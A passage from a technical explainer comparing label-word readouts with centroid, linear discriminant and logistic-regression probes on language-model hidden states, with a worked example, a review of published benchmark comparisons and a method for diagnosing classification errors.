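With m = (μ_a + μ_b) / 2 for the midpoint between the means, the boundary is

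(h − m) · (μ_a − μ_b) = 0.

It is a hyperplane through the midpoint, and its normal vector is the difference of the means.

The centroid rule ignores how widely the hidden states spread around their means. Linear discriminant analysis takes this into account. It models each class as a bell-shaped cloud with its own mean and assumes that all classes share one covariance matrix Σ, which records how much each number in the hidden state varies within a class and how the numbers vary together. The logarithm of the ratio of the two densities at h is

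−½ (h − μ_a)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ_a) + ½ (h − μ_b)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ_b).

Because Σ is the same for both classes, the terms that are quadratic in h cancel, and the expression simplifies to

(h − m) · Σ⁻¹(μ_a − μ_b).

The boundary, where this expression equals zero, passes through the same midpoint, but its normal vector is Σ⁻¹(μ_a − μ_b). The inverse matrix gives less weight to directions in which the classes spread widely. If the spread is the same in every direction, the result is the centroid rule. If classes a and b make up shares π_a and π_b of the texts, the discriminant also adds ln(π_a / π_b) to the expression, which moves the boundary towards the rarer class.

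The usual linear probe is logistic regression, which makes no assumption about the shape of the clouds. It sets the probability of class a to

p(a | h) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b)))

and searches for the w and b that minimise

−(1/N) Σ_i log p(y_i | h_i) + α ‖w‖²,

where y_i is the correct label of training text i and N is the number of training texts. The last term is a penalty on large weights. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* uses this form and chooses α on a separate development set. Because every training example influences w, logistic regression can find a better direction than the difference of means when the means don't show where the classes separate best, as *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) points out.

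Logistic regression can give the same boundary as either of the other two methods. It matches the discriminant's boundary when the penalty is almost zero and there is plenty of data that fits the discriminant's assumptions. With classes of equal size and a very strong penalty, it matches the centroid boundary, because all predictions then stay near 50% and the combined effect of the examples is to point w along μ_a − μ_b.

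With more than two classes, the centroid rule and the discriminant apply the same formulas to each pair of classes. Logistic regression computes one weighted sum per class and applies softmax to the sums.

### A worked example

Suppose again that each hidden state has two numbers. Hidden states for positive reviews have a mean of (3, 2), and those for negative reviews have a mean of (2, 0). The two classes are equally common, and both are normally distributed with a variance of 4 in the first number, 0.25 in the second and no correlation between the two. The label-difference vector, "positive" minus "negative", is (1, 0.5).

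Each rule computes a score w · h and picks "positive" if the score exceeds a threshold. Within a class, the scores have mean w · μ and variance 4w₁² + 0.25w₂².

For the output head, w is (1, 0.5) and the threshold is 0. The average score is 1 × 3 + 0.5 × 2 = 4 for positive reviews and 1 × 2 + 0.5 × 0 = 2 for negative ones. The variance is 4 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.25 = 4.06, so the standard deviation is 2.02. The positive mean is 4 / 2.02 = 1.98 standard deviations above the threshold, so with normally distributed scores, the head classifies 97.6% of positive reviews correctly. The negative mean is also above the threshold, by 0.99 standard deviations, so the head classifies only 16.1% of negative reviews correctly. The average accuracy is 56.8%.

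The best threshold for this w is 3, halfway between the two average scores. Each average is then 1 / 2.02 = 0.50 standard deviations from the threshold, and accuracy is 69.0%, the highest a score correction could achieve here.

For the centroid rule, w is (3, 2) − (2, 0) = (1, 2). The midpoint is (2.5, 1), so the threshold is 1 × 2.5 + 2 × 1 = 4.5. The discriminant divides each entry of (1, 2) by its variance, which gives w = (1 / 4, 2 / 0.25) = (0.25, 8) and a threshold of 0.25 × 2.5 + 8 × 1 = 8.625. The remaining steps are the same:

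| Rule | w | Mean score, positive | Mean score, negative | Standard deviation | Threshold | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output head | (1, 0.5) | 4 | 2 | 2.02 | 0 | 56.8% |
| Output head, best shift | (1, 0.5) | 4 | 2 | 2.02 | 3 | 69.0% |
| Centroid rule | (1, 2) | 7 | 2 | 2.24 | 4.5 | 86.8% |
| Linear discriminant | (0.25, 8) | 16.75 | 0.5 | 4.03 | 8.625 | 97.8% |

With enough training examples and a weak penalty, logistic regression would give w = (0.25, 8) and b = −8.625, and so also reach 97.8%, the highest accuracy any rule can achieve on these two classes.

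Four individual reviews show where the rules part:

| Hidden state | More likely class | Output head | Best shift | Centroid rule | Discriminant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | negative | positive | negative | negative | negative |
| (4, 0) | negative | positive | positive | negative | negative |
| (4, 0.5) | negative | positive | positive | positive | negative |
| (0, 1.5) | positive | positive | negative | negative | positive |

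The output head classifies the last review correctly, but the shifted threshold misclassifies it. The shift makes some positive reviews wrong but corrects many more negative ones, so average accuracy rises.

Over both classes together, the two numbers have variances of 4.25 and 1.25. Rescaling both to variance one before computing the centroids raises the centroid rule's accuracy from 86.8% to 96.8%, close to the discriminant's. Rescaling works so well here because the two numbers are uncorrelated within each class. The discriminant also corrects for correlations, which scaling numbers one at a time cannot do.

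Two directions can be similar and still perform differently. The cosine of the angle between (1, 2) and (0.25, 8) is 0.91 (1 would mean the same direction), but their accuracies differ by 11 points. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026) found an average cosine of 0.85 between the mean-difference and logistic directions across the 28 layers of one model. Both directions ranked the examples almost perfectly there, so the difference hardly mattered, but it could matter on a harder task.

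### When the output head and the centroid rule coincide

The output head's boundary is h · (E_a − E_b) = 0. It is the same hyperplane as the centroid boundary, with the same side for each class, if two conditions hold:

- The label-difference vector points along the difference of means: E_a − E_b = k(μ_a − μ_b) for some positive k.
- The thresholds agree. As the output head's threshold is zero, this requires ‖μ_a‖ = ‖μ_b‖.

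Neither condition holds in the worked example. The cosine between (1, 0.5) and (1, 2) is 0.8, and the squared lengths of the means are 13 and 4. Replacing the label-difference vector with (1, 2) would satisfy the first condition, but accuracy would only rise from 56.8% to 59.2% if the threshold stayed at zero. A score correction could then shift the threshold and raise accuracy to 86.8%, the same as the centroid rule.

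The final normalisation doesn't guarantee the second condition. Even if all hidden states had the same length, a widely spread class would have a shorter average vector than a compact one.

The threshold also matters for fitted rules. Liu and colleagues define a mean-difference probe that compares h · (μ_a − μ_b) with zero, which would give the same 59.2% on the example. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) uses the same direction but puts the boundary halfway between the projected class means, so its probe is the centroid rule.

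Buckmann and Hill describe the difference between a probe and the output head by splitting the probe's log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), into parts. One part is the gap between the two label-word logits, another is a learned adjustment that uses only those logits, and the rest comes from directions that the logits don't cover. A similar split works for the example. The discriminant's vector (0.25, 8) equals 3.4 × (1, 0.5) + (−3.15, 6.3), and the second vector is perpendicular to the label-difference vector. The log-odds of "positive" are therefore

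3.4 (z_positive − z_negative) − 3.15 h₁ + 6.3 h₂ − 8.625.

A score correction can change the factor 3.4 and the constant, but the two middle terms are out of its reach.

In real models, the match is a matter of degree. Yang and colleagues measure it by projecting the difference of class means onto the unit-length label-difference vector and dividing by the variance of the hidden states along that vector. A high value means the label words separate the class means well relative to that variance.

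### Neural collapse

In a network trained only to sort inputs into fixed classes, training can bring about both conditions. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, trained three kinds of image classifier on seven datasets and continued long after the networks had stopped making errors on the training images. They called what happened neural collapse, and it has four parts:

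- The last-layer vectors of each class shrink towards their class mean.
- The class means, measured from the overall mean, become equally long and equally far apart in angle.
- The weight vectors of the final layer become proportional to these means.
- The network ends up choosing the class with the nearest mean.

The third part makes the directions match, and the equal lengths help the thresholds match. After complete collapse, fitting a centroid rule would not help, because the network would already be using one.

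Even image classifiers may show neural collapse only on their training images. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) found that a standard network for small photographs showed it on training images but not on test images.

Language models train under conditions much less favourable to neural collapse. *Linguistic Collapse* (Wu and Papyan, 2024) lists four conditions that they don't meet. First, the number of classes should normally be at most one more than the number of dimensions in the hidden state, but a vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens. Second, classes should be equal in size, but some tokens are far more common than others. Third, similar inputs should belong to the same class, but the same words can have different continuations. In the paper's collection of children's stories, a comma follows an opening "Once upon a time"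 only three-quarters of the time. Fourth, training should continue past zero error, but most language models see their data only a few times.

Wu and Papyan trained 230 small models, with 3.4 million to 205 million parameters, on these stories. The average hidden state before a token did not come to match that token's un-embedding vector. But the predictions of larger and longer-trained models more often matched those of a nearest-mean rule, so some parts of neural collapse appear even though the weights and means don't match.

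Scale alone is unlikely to complete the process. Abrahao (2026), in *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden*, measured 14 models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. In 13 of them, differences between contexts that precede the same token accounted for 79% to 91% of the variance in hidden states one layer before the last. Abrahao argues that this spread stores information about the context, and proves for a simplified case with two tokens per category that some spread must remain whenever the choice between the tokens depends on context.

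Even complete collapse would not make label words reliable. The vector of "positive" would then match the average hidden state over all the places in the training text where that word comes next, whereas the centroid rule averages only over prompts that contain favourable reviews.

### More dimensions than examples

A linear probe on hidden states of 4,096 numbers has 4,097 adjustable values, counting the constant b. To fit 100 labelled reviews perfectly, it only has to solve 100 equations, w · h_i + b = 1 for each positive review and w · h_i + b = −1 for each negative one. With 4,097 unknowns, there is almost always a solution, even if the labels are random. Perfect training accuracy is therefore no evidence that the probe has learned anything about sentiment.

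With very few examples, even single numbers can mislead. Buckmann and Hill calculate how many of the 4,096 would separate two classes perfectly by pure chance, given n examples per class:

4096 × 2(n!)² / (2n)!.

For five examples per class the answer is more than 30, and it stays above one up to seven per class.

The plain discriminant also cannot invert Σ, because with N examples and C classes, the estimated covariance matrix contains variation in at most N − C directions. For 32 reviews in two classes, that is 30 directions out of 4,096, and the estimated variance in the others is zero. A common workaround is to ignore the zero-variance directions. Qu shows that in one family of discriminant methods, when each class has the same number of examples, this discards exactly the information that distinguishes the classes. Changing the number of processor threads changed these methods' accuracies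 by up to 12 percentage points, and by 57 for one variant.

Shrinkage is a better remedy. It replaces Σ with

(1 − s) Σ + s v I,

where v is the average variance, I is the identity matrix and s lies between 0 and 1. At s = 0 this is the plain discriminant and at s = 1 the centroid rule. In the worked example, s = 0.5 gives an accuracy of 95.9%. That is slightly worse than the discriminant with the true Σ, but with few examples nobody knows the true Σ. Qu uses the Ledoit–Wolf method, which calculates a suitable s from the data.

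For logistic regression, the penalty α has a similar role. In an earlier evaluation, Qu left the penalty at the software's default, and the probe scored 3 to 4 percentage points lower than with a penalty chosen by cross-validation. Cross-validation splits the training texts into several parts, fits the probe on all but one, tests it on the remaining part and repeats this for each part. Buckmann and Hill found the exact penalty much less important and took the weakest one that their software tried. Because these results differ and tuning takes little time once the hidden states exist, the penalty is worth tuning.

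Reducing the number of dimensions also helps. In Buckmann and Hill's data, accuracy often peaked at 30 to 50 principal components. Ten components typically captured 63% of the variance in hidden states when the prompt included instructions, compared with 39% without them. This concentration helps explain why a probe with thousands of weights can learn from a few dozen texts.

A last remedy is to start from the label words. *Text Is Just Another Shot in Vision-Language Models* (2026) fits image classifiers with a penalty on ‖W − W₀‖² instead of ‖W‖², where W₀ holds the weights the model derives from the class names. With few examples, the classifier stays close to W₀, and the penalty has less influence as examples are added. Uddin and colleagues apply the same idea to a language model. With 512 labeled examples, their best single classifier was most often a mixture of a fitted rule and the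 label-word scores, but with more examples, purely fitted rules usually did best.

Each setting the user picks by accuracy is another chance to overfit. Uddin and colleagues choose among 113 candidate classifiers for each task, using validation texts and cross-validation but never the test set. They also disclose that test results on their 11 main datasets influenced the method's design, and they ran a fixed version on six further datasets as a cleaner check.

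### Choosing a rule and testing it

Qu compared the three fitted rules on vectors from three embedding models, which turn a text into a single vector. One task was to sort bank customers' questions into 77 types, with five labelled examples of each. The accuracies were:

| Model | Numbers per vector | Centroid rule | Discriminant with shrinkage | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniLM | 384 | 76.8% | 77.1% | 79.7% |
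| BGE-large | 1,024 | 84.6% | 82.1% | 85.4% |
| E5-Mistral | 4,096 | 60.2% | 76.0% | 72.0% |

Across four datasets and two to ten examples per class, the discriminant beat both other rules in all 16 tests on E5-Mistral. On BGE-large, it lost to the centroid rule in all 16. Reducing E5-Mistral's vectors to 1,024 dimensions left the ranking of the rules unchanged, so the number of dimensions wasn't the cause. Qu suspects that distances between E5-Mistral's raw vectors don't reflect class well, and that the discriminant corrects for this.

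E5-Mistral is the closest of the three to the prompted models discussed here, because only it was built from a model that predicts the next token. The discriminant with shrinkage is therefore worth trying on the prompted models' hidden states, although one model, retrained to produce embeddings, is weak evidence. With a handful of examples per class, the centroid rule is a sensible first attempt because it has nothing to tune. If logistic regression does much better in a first trial, uneven spread may be the reason, and Qu suggests trying the discriminant. Logistic regression is the safer choice when there are more labels and the classes have clearly different shapes.

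Useful training sets can be small. *Token-based Decision Criteria Are Suboptimal in In-context Learning* used 16 examples per class for its centroids. In most of Buckmann and Hill's 17 tasks, 60 to 75 examples per class were enough for a probe on Llama-2-7B to outperform GPT-4's answers. Liu and colleagues saw no significant gain beyond 800 examples per dataset.

The test set may need to be larger than the training set. Buckmann and Hill calculate how wide the 95% confidence interval is when a classifier gets 75% of its test texts right:

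| Test texts | Width of the interval |
|---|---|
| 25 | 36 points |
| 50 | 25 points |
| 100 | 18 points |
| 250 | 11 points |

With 50 test texts, then, a measured gap of ten points between two rules may be chance.

The test texts should also come from wherever the classifier will be used. Liu and colleagues trained a logistic probe to recognise true answers on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The probe was right 82% of the time on new questions from the same set, but averaged only 54% across eight other datasets, where guessing would give 50%.

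## Comparing the rules on the same data

A fitted rule can beat the output head for reasons unrelated to the direction of the label-difference vector. The prompt may be poor, the threshold may be badly set, or the fitted rule may benefit from labelled examples that the label-word scores don't use. Published comparisons often mix these causes, so a large gap needs to be broken down by cause.

### A fair test

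In a fair test, every rule gets the same prompts and the same labelled examples. Every rule also faces the same test texts, which nobody has used to make any choice. The rules differ only in what they do with the labelled examples:

| Rule | Use of the labelled examples |
|---|---|
| Output head, plain | none |
| Output head, tuned | choose the prompt wording and label words, fit a threshold |
| Centroid rule | average the hidden states of each class |
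| Linear probe | fit the weights, choose the penalty |

Studies often leave out the tuned output head. In the worked example with positive and negative reviews, the linear discriminant beat the plain output head by 41 points. About 12 of those points come from the threshold, which a user can correct without access to the hidden states.

Demonstrations are labelled examples too, so comparing a probe trained on 20 reviews with a prompt is fair only if the prompt includes some of those reviews as demonstrations. Changing the wording or demonstrations also changes the hidden states, so the fitted rules have to be refitted for each prompt.

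The result also depends on which examples the user happened to label, so it is worth repeating the whole procedure with several random draws and reporting the spread. Only the texts on which two rules disagree affect the comparison between them. Suppose they disagree on 30 of 200 reviews, and the probe is right on 20 of those and the output head on 10. The probe is five percentage points more accurate, but two equally good rules would differ by at least that much by chance about one time in ten.

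Users need labelled examples to check how well a prompt works, even if the prompt contains no demonstrations. Buckmann and Hill, both at the Bank of England, used the same labelled examples to test GPT-4's answers and to train and test a probe on Llama-2-7B by cross-validation. They drew 250 samples of each size, up to 400 texts. GPT-4 was reliably ahead at some sample size in only three of 17 tasks, while the probe was reliably ahead in seven by the largest sizes. A sample large enough to show a reliable difference between the two was nearly always large enough to train a probe at least as good as GPT-4.

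### Hidden Calibration on ten datasets

The largest comparison of label words with a centroid rule is *Token-based Decision Criteria Are Suboptimal in In-context Learning*, which calls its centroid rule Hidden Calibration. It covers ten datasets and six models: GPT2-XL, OPT-2.7B, three sizes of Llama 2, and Llama-3-8B. Each dataset supplies 512 texts for fitting and another 512 for testing. The prompts use the template "Input: [text] Label:" with zero, one, four or eight demonstrations, and contain no instructions.

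To fit the centroids, the researchers built 16 prompts per class, each containing the demonstrations and another text with a known label. On the two models where they tried it, cosine similarity worked as well as ordinary distance.

They compared this rule with the plain readout and with contextual, domain-context and batch correction. Two further competitors used the probabilities of the whole vocabulary. One was a centroid rule on those probabilities, and the other was a nearest-neighbour rule, which looks for the three labelled examples with the most similar probabilities. Each experiment ran five times. With eight demonstrations, the published tables give these average macro F1 scores, in percent:

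| Model | Plain readout | Batch correction | Better whole-vocabulary rule | Centroid rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 27.9 | 42.3 | 38.1 | 48.6 |
| OPT-2.7B | 29.0 | 36.2 | 44.9 | 57.1 |
| Llama-2-7B | 39.2 | 44.4 | 52.9 | 58.3 |
| Llama-3-8B | 43.4 | 49.7 | 50.7 | 59.6 |
| Llama-2-13B | 40.8 | 44.3 | 52.9 | 59.9 |
| Llama-2-34B | 41.5 | 47.3 | 57.4 | 69.2 |

Batch correction was the best of the three score corrections on every model, and the centroid rule beat it by 6 to 22 points. The Llama-3-8B row needed recalculating because the paper has no news results for that model with eight demonstrations but still divides the sum of the other nine scores by ten, which gives the centroid rule 53.6 instead of 59.6. For Llama-2-34B, the one-demonstration averages match the four-demonstration averages on every dataset, presumably because of a copying error, so the eight-demonstration figures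 are safer to use.

The averages hide large differences between datasets. For Llama-2-34B with eight demonstrations, the scores were:

| Dataset | Plain readout | Batch correction | Centroid rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| News topics (AGNews) | 9.2 | 18.3 | 83.0 |
| Restaurant reviews | 53.6 | 52.2 | 68.7 |
| Laptop reviews | 55.1 | 54.9 | 77.1 |
| Sentiment of poems | 26.5 | 25.9 | 31.6 |
| Does one text imply another (RTE) | 35.1 | 66.8 | 78.9 |
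| Emotion in tweets | 35.1 | 35.1 | 61.0 |
| Hate speech in tweets | 37.6 | 57.0 | 64.2 |
| Sentiment of tweets | 37.9 | 36.7 | 50.5 |
| Financial news | 36.1 | 35.9 | 92.0 |
| Film reviews (Rotten Tomatoes) | 88.7 | 90.2 | 84.8 |

On RTE, batch correction recovers 32 points of the 44-point gap between the plain readout and the centroid rule without using labels, so much of that gap came from the threshold. On financial news, it recovers nothing. This suggests a problem with the direction, although a threshold fitted to labels might have done better.

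Some of the lowest scores come from a readout that gave every text the same label. The hate speech score of 37.56, which was the same in all five runs, is the macro F1 of a classifier that gives all 512 tweets a label that 308 of them have. The accuracy of such a classifier is 60%, so macro F1 makes the failure look worse than accuracy would. On news topics, Llama-2-13B scored 9.17 in every run, which matches the result of giving all 512 stories a label that 115 of them have. Without the news dataset, the centroid rule's average lead over batch correction on Llama-2-13B shrinks from 15.6 to 10.4 points.

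Label-word methods did best on film reviews. With eight demonstrations, one of them had the top score on four of the six models, by one or two points on three and by seven on Llama-2-34B. The centroid rule also lost on tweet sentiment with GPT2-XL, scoring 27.5 against 38.3 for batch correction. At the other extreme, on an additional test that sorted questions into six types, no label-word method scored above 24 on any model, while the centroid rule scored between 56 and 76.

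The researchers also varied the number of labelled examples from one to 128 per class. The centroid rule led with one example per class and kept improving as examples were added, while the score corrections barely changed. But this test used only OPT-2.7B and four datasets (news, restaurants, laptops and poems). In the main results, with four demonstrations, the centroid rule averaged 54 on those datasets and the best label-word method averaged 21. On film reviews, which the test left out, the same model scored 84.0 with domain-context correction and 79.5 with the centroid rule. The centroid rule's lead with one example per class may therefore not hold on tasks where label words work well.

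### Labels that the corrections ignored

According to the paper, every method received the same number of training examples, for fairness. But the three score corrections don't use the labels of the final texts. Only the centroid rule and the two whole-vocabulary rules learned from those labels, which also explains why more examples didn't help the corrections.

A threshold fitted to the same 16 examples per class would have been a stronger baseline, as would LinC, a correction fitted to labels, which the paper cites but doesn't test. The count of 16 includes only the final text in each training prompt. Each prompt also contained up to eight labelled demonstrations, so copying the procedure might require more than 16 labelled texts per class.

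The prompts didn't help the label words much either. The template didn't describe the task, and some label words were odd because each had to be a single token. "Include" stood for one text implying another, and the four words for emotions in tweets were "anger", "joy", "positive" and "sad". A model can learn how to use such words from demonstrations, but a tuned prompt would also have named the task and might have used better words.

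Other omissions probably make the hidden states look worse than they are. The researchers chose the centroid rule because it was the simplest available, and they thought a win for such a crude classifier would be convincing. They didn't fit a full linear probe, which can find a better direction when the classes spread unevenly. They also left out fine-tuning, which trains the model's weights on the labelled examples, because they lacked the computing power.

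In most of the tasks tested with bare prompts, a centroid rule that used labelled examples beat label-word scores that used none. These results don't show how much of the lead would remain with a tuned prompt and a fitted threshold.

### How far the scores of two classes overlap

The same paper has a second measurement that deals with the threshold problem. It takes two labels, a and b, and only the test texts that truly belong to one of them. For each text it computes the difference between the scores of a and b, then draws one smooth curve for the distribution of this difference among the a texts and another for the b texts. Each curve encloses an area of one. The overlap is the area that lies under both:

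S = ∫ min(p_a(x), p_b(x)) dx,

where p_a and p_b are the heights of the two curves at the score difference x.

The overlap S determines the lowest error rate that any rule using this score difference can reach. At each value of x, the best guess is the class with the higher curve, and the texts under the lower curve are the errors. If both classes are equally common, each contributes half of all texts, so the error rate is at least S / 2. This minimum ranges from 0 when the curves don't overlap to 0.5, the same as guessing, when they overlap completely.

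In the worked example, the scores of positive and negative reviews overlap by 0.62 with the output head and by 0.26 with the centroid rule. With the best threshold, each rule's error rate is half its overlap: 31% for the output head and 13% for the centroid rule. Adding a constant to the score difference shifts the curves for positive and negative reviews by the same amount, so the overlap doesn't change. The overlap therefore compares the rules' directions regardless of their thresholds.

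The researchers computed the overlap for every pair of labels and averaged the results. On five datasets and four models, with four demonstrations, the label-word scores consistently overlapped much more than the centroid scores. Adding demonstrations widened the gap. On OPT-2.7B, it reduced the overlap of the centroid scores, while that of the label-word scores stayed high. The demonstrations separated the classes better in the hidden states, but mostly along directions that the label words don't use.

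This is better evidence against the label words than the F1 scores are, because no choice of threshold can explain it. But the five datasets again leave out film reviews. With more than two labels, the paper's score difference comes from probabilities that also depend on the other labels, so the separation between threshold and direction is only approximate. S / 2 is a limit for one score and one pair of labels, so another rule that uses more of the hidden state can do better.

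### Whether the whole vocabulary contains less information

With eight demonstrations, the better of the two whole-vocabulary rules on each model scored 5 to 12 points lower than the centroid rule, even though it had the same labels. *Token-based Decision Criteria Are Suboptimal in In-context Learning* concludes that token probabilities are less informative than hidden states. It argues that the model computes the logits from the hidden state alone, so the logits cannot contain anything about the text that the hidden state lacks.

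That argument rules out a gain in information, but it doesn't establish a loss. Let E be the output head, with one row per token, so that z = Eh is the list of all logits. If E has full column rank, meaning that none of its columns is a combination of the others, the calculation can be reversed:

h = (EᵀE)⁻¹Eᵀz.

For Qwen3-8B, this means solving about 152,000 equations for 4,096 unknowns. A trained matrix with so many more rows than columns plausibly has full column rank, and anyone with the weights can check this.

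Softmax then loses very little, because the probabilities still determine the differences between logits. Take the earlier hidden state (2, 1), with the un-embedding vectors (3, 1) for "positive" and (1, 2) for "negative", and add a third token with the vector (0, 1). The logits are 7, 4 and 1. We can work out from the probabilities alone that the first logit exceeds the second by 3 and the third by 6. Solving the resulting equations, 2h₁ − h₂ = 3 and 3h₁ = 6, recovers the hidden state (2, 1).

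Softmax discards information along at most one direction. Moving along that direction would raise every logit by the same amount, which changes no probability and so cannot affect the readout.

Distorted distances explain the lower scores better. A centroid rule compares distances between lists of probabilities, and these depend almost entirely on the few most likely tokens. If one token's probability rises from 50% to 55%, the squared distance grows by 0.0025. If another's rises from 0.01% to 0.1%, the squared distance grows by less than 0.000001, even though this tenfold rise may be much stronger evidence of the class.

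Using logits instead of probabilities would not fully solve this. The squared distance between the logits of h and those of a centroid μ is

‖E(h − μ)‖² = (h − μ)ᵀEᵀE(h − μ),

which stretches some directions of the hidden state and shrinks others. A linear probe is less sensitive to this, because for every w there are weights on the logits that give exactly the same score, namely E(EᵀE)⁻¹w. With enough data and a weak penalty, a probe on the logits should therefore do about as well as one on the hidden states.

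The results on individual datasets also fit this explanation. On news topics with eight demonstrations, the nearest-neighbour rule on probabilities scored 79.6 with Llama-2-13B, close to the centroid rule's 80.5 on hidden states. With Llama-2-7B, the nearest-neighbour rule scored higher, 69.4 to 59.2. The hidden state is still the more convenient input, because it is much shorter and avoids the rounding errors from reversing the calculation. A short list of top probabilities from a commercial interface leaves out most of the equations needed to recover the hidden state.

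### Giving the label words the same examples

Buckmann and Hill come closest to a fair test. Their 17 tasks have two to four classes each, and their prompts state the task and the permitted answers. They compared three rules on the same prompts: the readout, a logistic regression on the label-word logits, and a logistic regression on the hidden state. They repeated the comparison on 50 random splits of each dataset, holding out 20% of the texts for testing each time.

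The regression on the logits is the tuned output head that other studies lack. It learns from the same labels as the probe but can only shift and reweight the label-word scores. With enough examples it always beat the plain readout, though in some tasks the readout left little room for improvement. The probe on the hidden state did better still, so directions in the hidden state beyond those behind the label-word scores contributed information that adjusting the scores could not supply.

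With 100 labelled texts in total, the probes had these average accuracies over the 17 tasks:

| Model | Readout | Probe on the hidden state |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 62% | 80% |
| Llama-2-13B | 66% | 79% |
| Zephyr 3B | 63% | 79% |

GPT-4's answers averaged 77%. With ten labelled texts, the Llama-2-7B probe averaged 69% and beat that model's readout in nine tasks. With 400, it averaged 83%. GPT-4 dates from 2023, so a current commercial model would probably be harder to beat.

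Here too, the gap between the readout and the probe depends heavily on the task. In classifying tweets by their stance on atheism, the Llama-2-7B readout was right 24% of the time and the probe 77%. For film reviews the figures were 89% and 90%, and GPT-4 scored 92%. On Llama-2-13B, the readout beat the probe by 65% to 61% on hate speech and by 97% to 96% on one set of legal questions. GPT-4 stayed ahead of the Llama-2-7B probe at every training size on film reviews, another set of legal questions, stances on feminism and statements about monetary policy.

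Part of the gap arises because Buckmann and Hill compressed the weights of Llama-2-7B to four bits each so that it would run on an ordinary computer. An eight-bit version substantially improved the readout in most of the tasks they checked, but made less difference to the probe. Hidden Calibration also compressed its two largest models, which may have put their label words at a similar disadvantage.

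Buckmann and Hill also compared demonstrations with a probe on six tasks. They put two, three or five labelled examples per class into the prompt, and trained the probe on the same number using prompts without demonstrations. The demonstrations were consistently better in two tasks. In both, accuracy seemed to have levelled off by five examples per class, so a probe with more data might well overtake them. Putting labelled texts in the prompt is therefore a serious alternative to fitting a rule when there are only a handful. With dozens it takes much more compute, because the model has to process all of them again for every new text.

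Demonstrations rarely improved the probe itself in this study. They did improve Hidden Calibration on every model except GPT2-XL. On Llama-2-7B, its average rose from 46.5 with no demonstrations to 58.3 with eight. The two methods may differ because Buckmann and Hill's prompts already explained the task, whereas Hidden Calibration used a bare template, so only the demonstrations showed what the task was.

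### Newer models and fine-tuning

The gap between answers and probes also appears in more recent models. Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026), in *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, tested seven open-weight models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on questions such as "Which is larger, 5.7 × 10² or 580?" The models made no mistakes when both numbers had the same notation. With mixed notation, they answered correctly 50% to 70% of the time (guessing gives 50%), while linear probes were 94% to 99% accurate. Qwen3-8B, the most accurate of the seven on both measures, answered 70.0% correctly, and its probe reached 98.9%.

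This comparison favours the probes in several ways. The probes were trained on labelled pairs, while the prompt contained one solved example. The probes could also use whichever layer worked best. And the model had to write out one of the two numbers in the question, rather than choose between fixed label words. Some of the failures seem to come from the prompt. Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B almost always answered with the second number, and Yuchi and colleagues report that more demonstrations improved accuracy.

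Yuchi and colleagues also compared the probes with fine-tuned models, a comparison missing from the Hidden Calibration study. Training the models on the task raised the average accuracy of their written answers from 57.3% to 91.6%, while probes on the original models averaged 96.4%. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the trained model's answers were more accurate than the probe, at 96.4% against 94.8%. Adding the probe's error to the training objective raised the average answer accuracy further, to 94.8%. Training on labelled examples therefore closes most of the original gap between the models' answers and the probes.

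A stronger model can also do well without any training. With the same single example in the prompt, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 answered 94.2% of the questions correctly and the smaller GPT-4.1-mini 92.1%. Nobody outside OpenAI can fit a probe to these models' hidden states, so it is unknown whether one would be more accurate.

Within one family of open models, Hidden Calibration's lead over batch correction grew with model size, from 14 points on Llama-2-7B to 16 on the 13B model and 22 on the 34B model, although compression may have contributed to the increase. None of the comparisons described here fits a rule to the hidden states of an open-weight model above 34 billion parameters, so they provide little evidence about the largest models now available.

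### Grammar and plausibility

A probe can also do worse than a model's probabilities when the two measure different things. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* compares a probe with the average log probability of a sentence's tokens, which involves no label words. The researchers took 50,000 ordinary English sentences and damaged a copy of each by inserting, deleting or shuffling words. They trained the probe to tell the originals from the damaged copies, then tested it on sentences that linguists had written or people had judged. The six models were versions of OLMo, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 with 1 to 9 billion parameters.

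The probe recognised grammatical English better than sentence probability did, but sentence probability did better on pairs of grammatical sentences that differed only in how plausible their meaning was. This is what one would hope for, since the probe was trained on damaged grammar. It also means that which method does better depends on the distinction the test labels reflect.

Which method does better also depends on the measure. The researchers applied two measures to the same Dutch sentences. One was the share of matched pairs in which the grammatical sentence scored higher than its nearly identical ungrammatical partner. The other compared every grammatical sentence with every ungrammatical one, including those with quite different words. For Gemma-2-9B, sentence probability did better on matched pairs (86% to 84%), but the English-trained probe did better when all sentences were compared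 (73% to 63%). The other three models tested on Dutch showed the same reversal.

A likely reason is that a sentence's probability depends on how common its words are as well as on its grammar. The sentences in a matched pair share nearly all their words, so the effect of word frequency mostly cancels out. When unrelated sentences are compared, a grammatical sentence full of rare words can score below an ungrammatical one made of common words. A classifier that receives one text at a time has no matched sentence to compare it with, so the comparison across all sentences is the more relevant measure for classification.

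## Finding out why the output head gets it wrong

When label words classify badly, the cause is usually one of three faults. The hidden states of the classes may overlap, so that no linear boundary separates them well, and the remedy is a different prompt, layer or model. The classes may be separable, but along a different direction from the label-difference vector, and the remedy is a rule fitted to the hidden states. Or a token that isn't a label, such as a line break, may have the highest score. Comparing only the scores of the label words removes this last fault.

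### Four accuracies on the same texts

A user with labelled examples can tell these faults apart by measuring accuracy in four ways on the same test texts. The table shows the four accuracies for the earlier worked example, in which positive reviews average (3, 2) and negative ones (2, 0). We also assume that a line break outscores both label words on half of the reviews, regardless of sentiment.

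| What decides the label | Accuracy | Reason for the gain over the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Highest-scoring token in the vocabulary | 28.4% | |
| Higher-scoring label word | 56.8% | other tokens no longer count |
| Label words with the best threshold | 69.0% | the boundary has shifted |
| Well-trained linear probe | 97.8% | the boundary has turned |

The last 2.2% of reviews are errors caused by overlap. The first accuracy cannot exceed the second, because a label word that scores highest in the whole vocabulary also scores higher than the other label word. The third row shows how much a score correction could recover.

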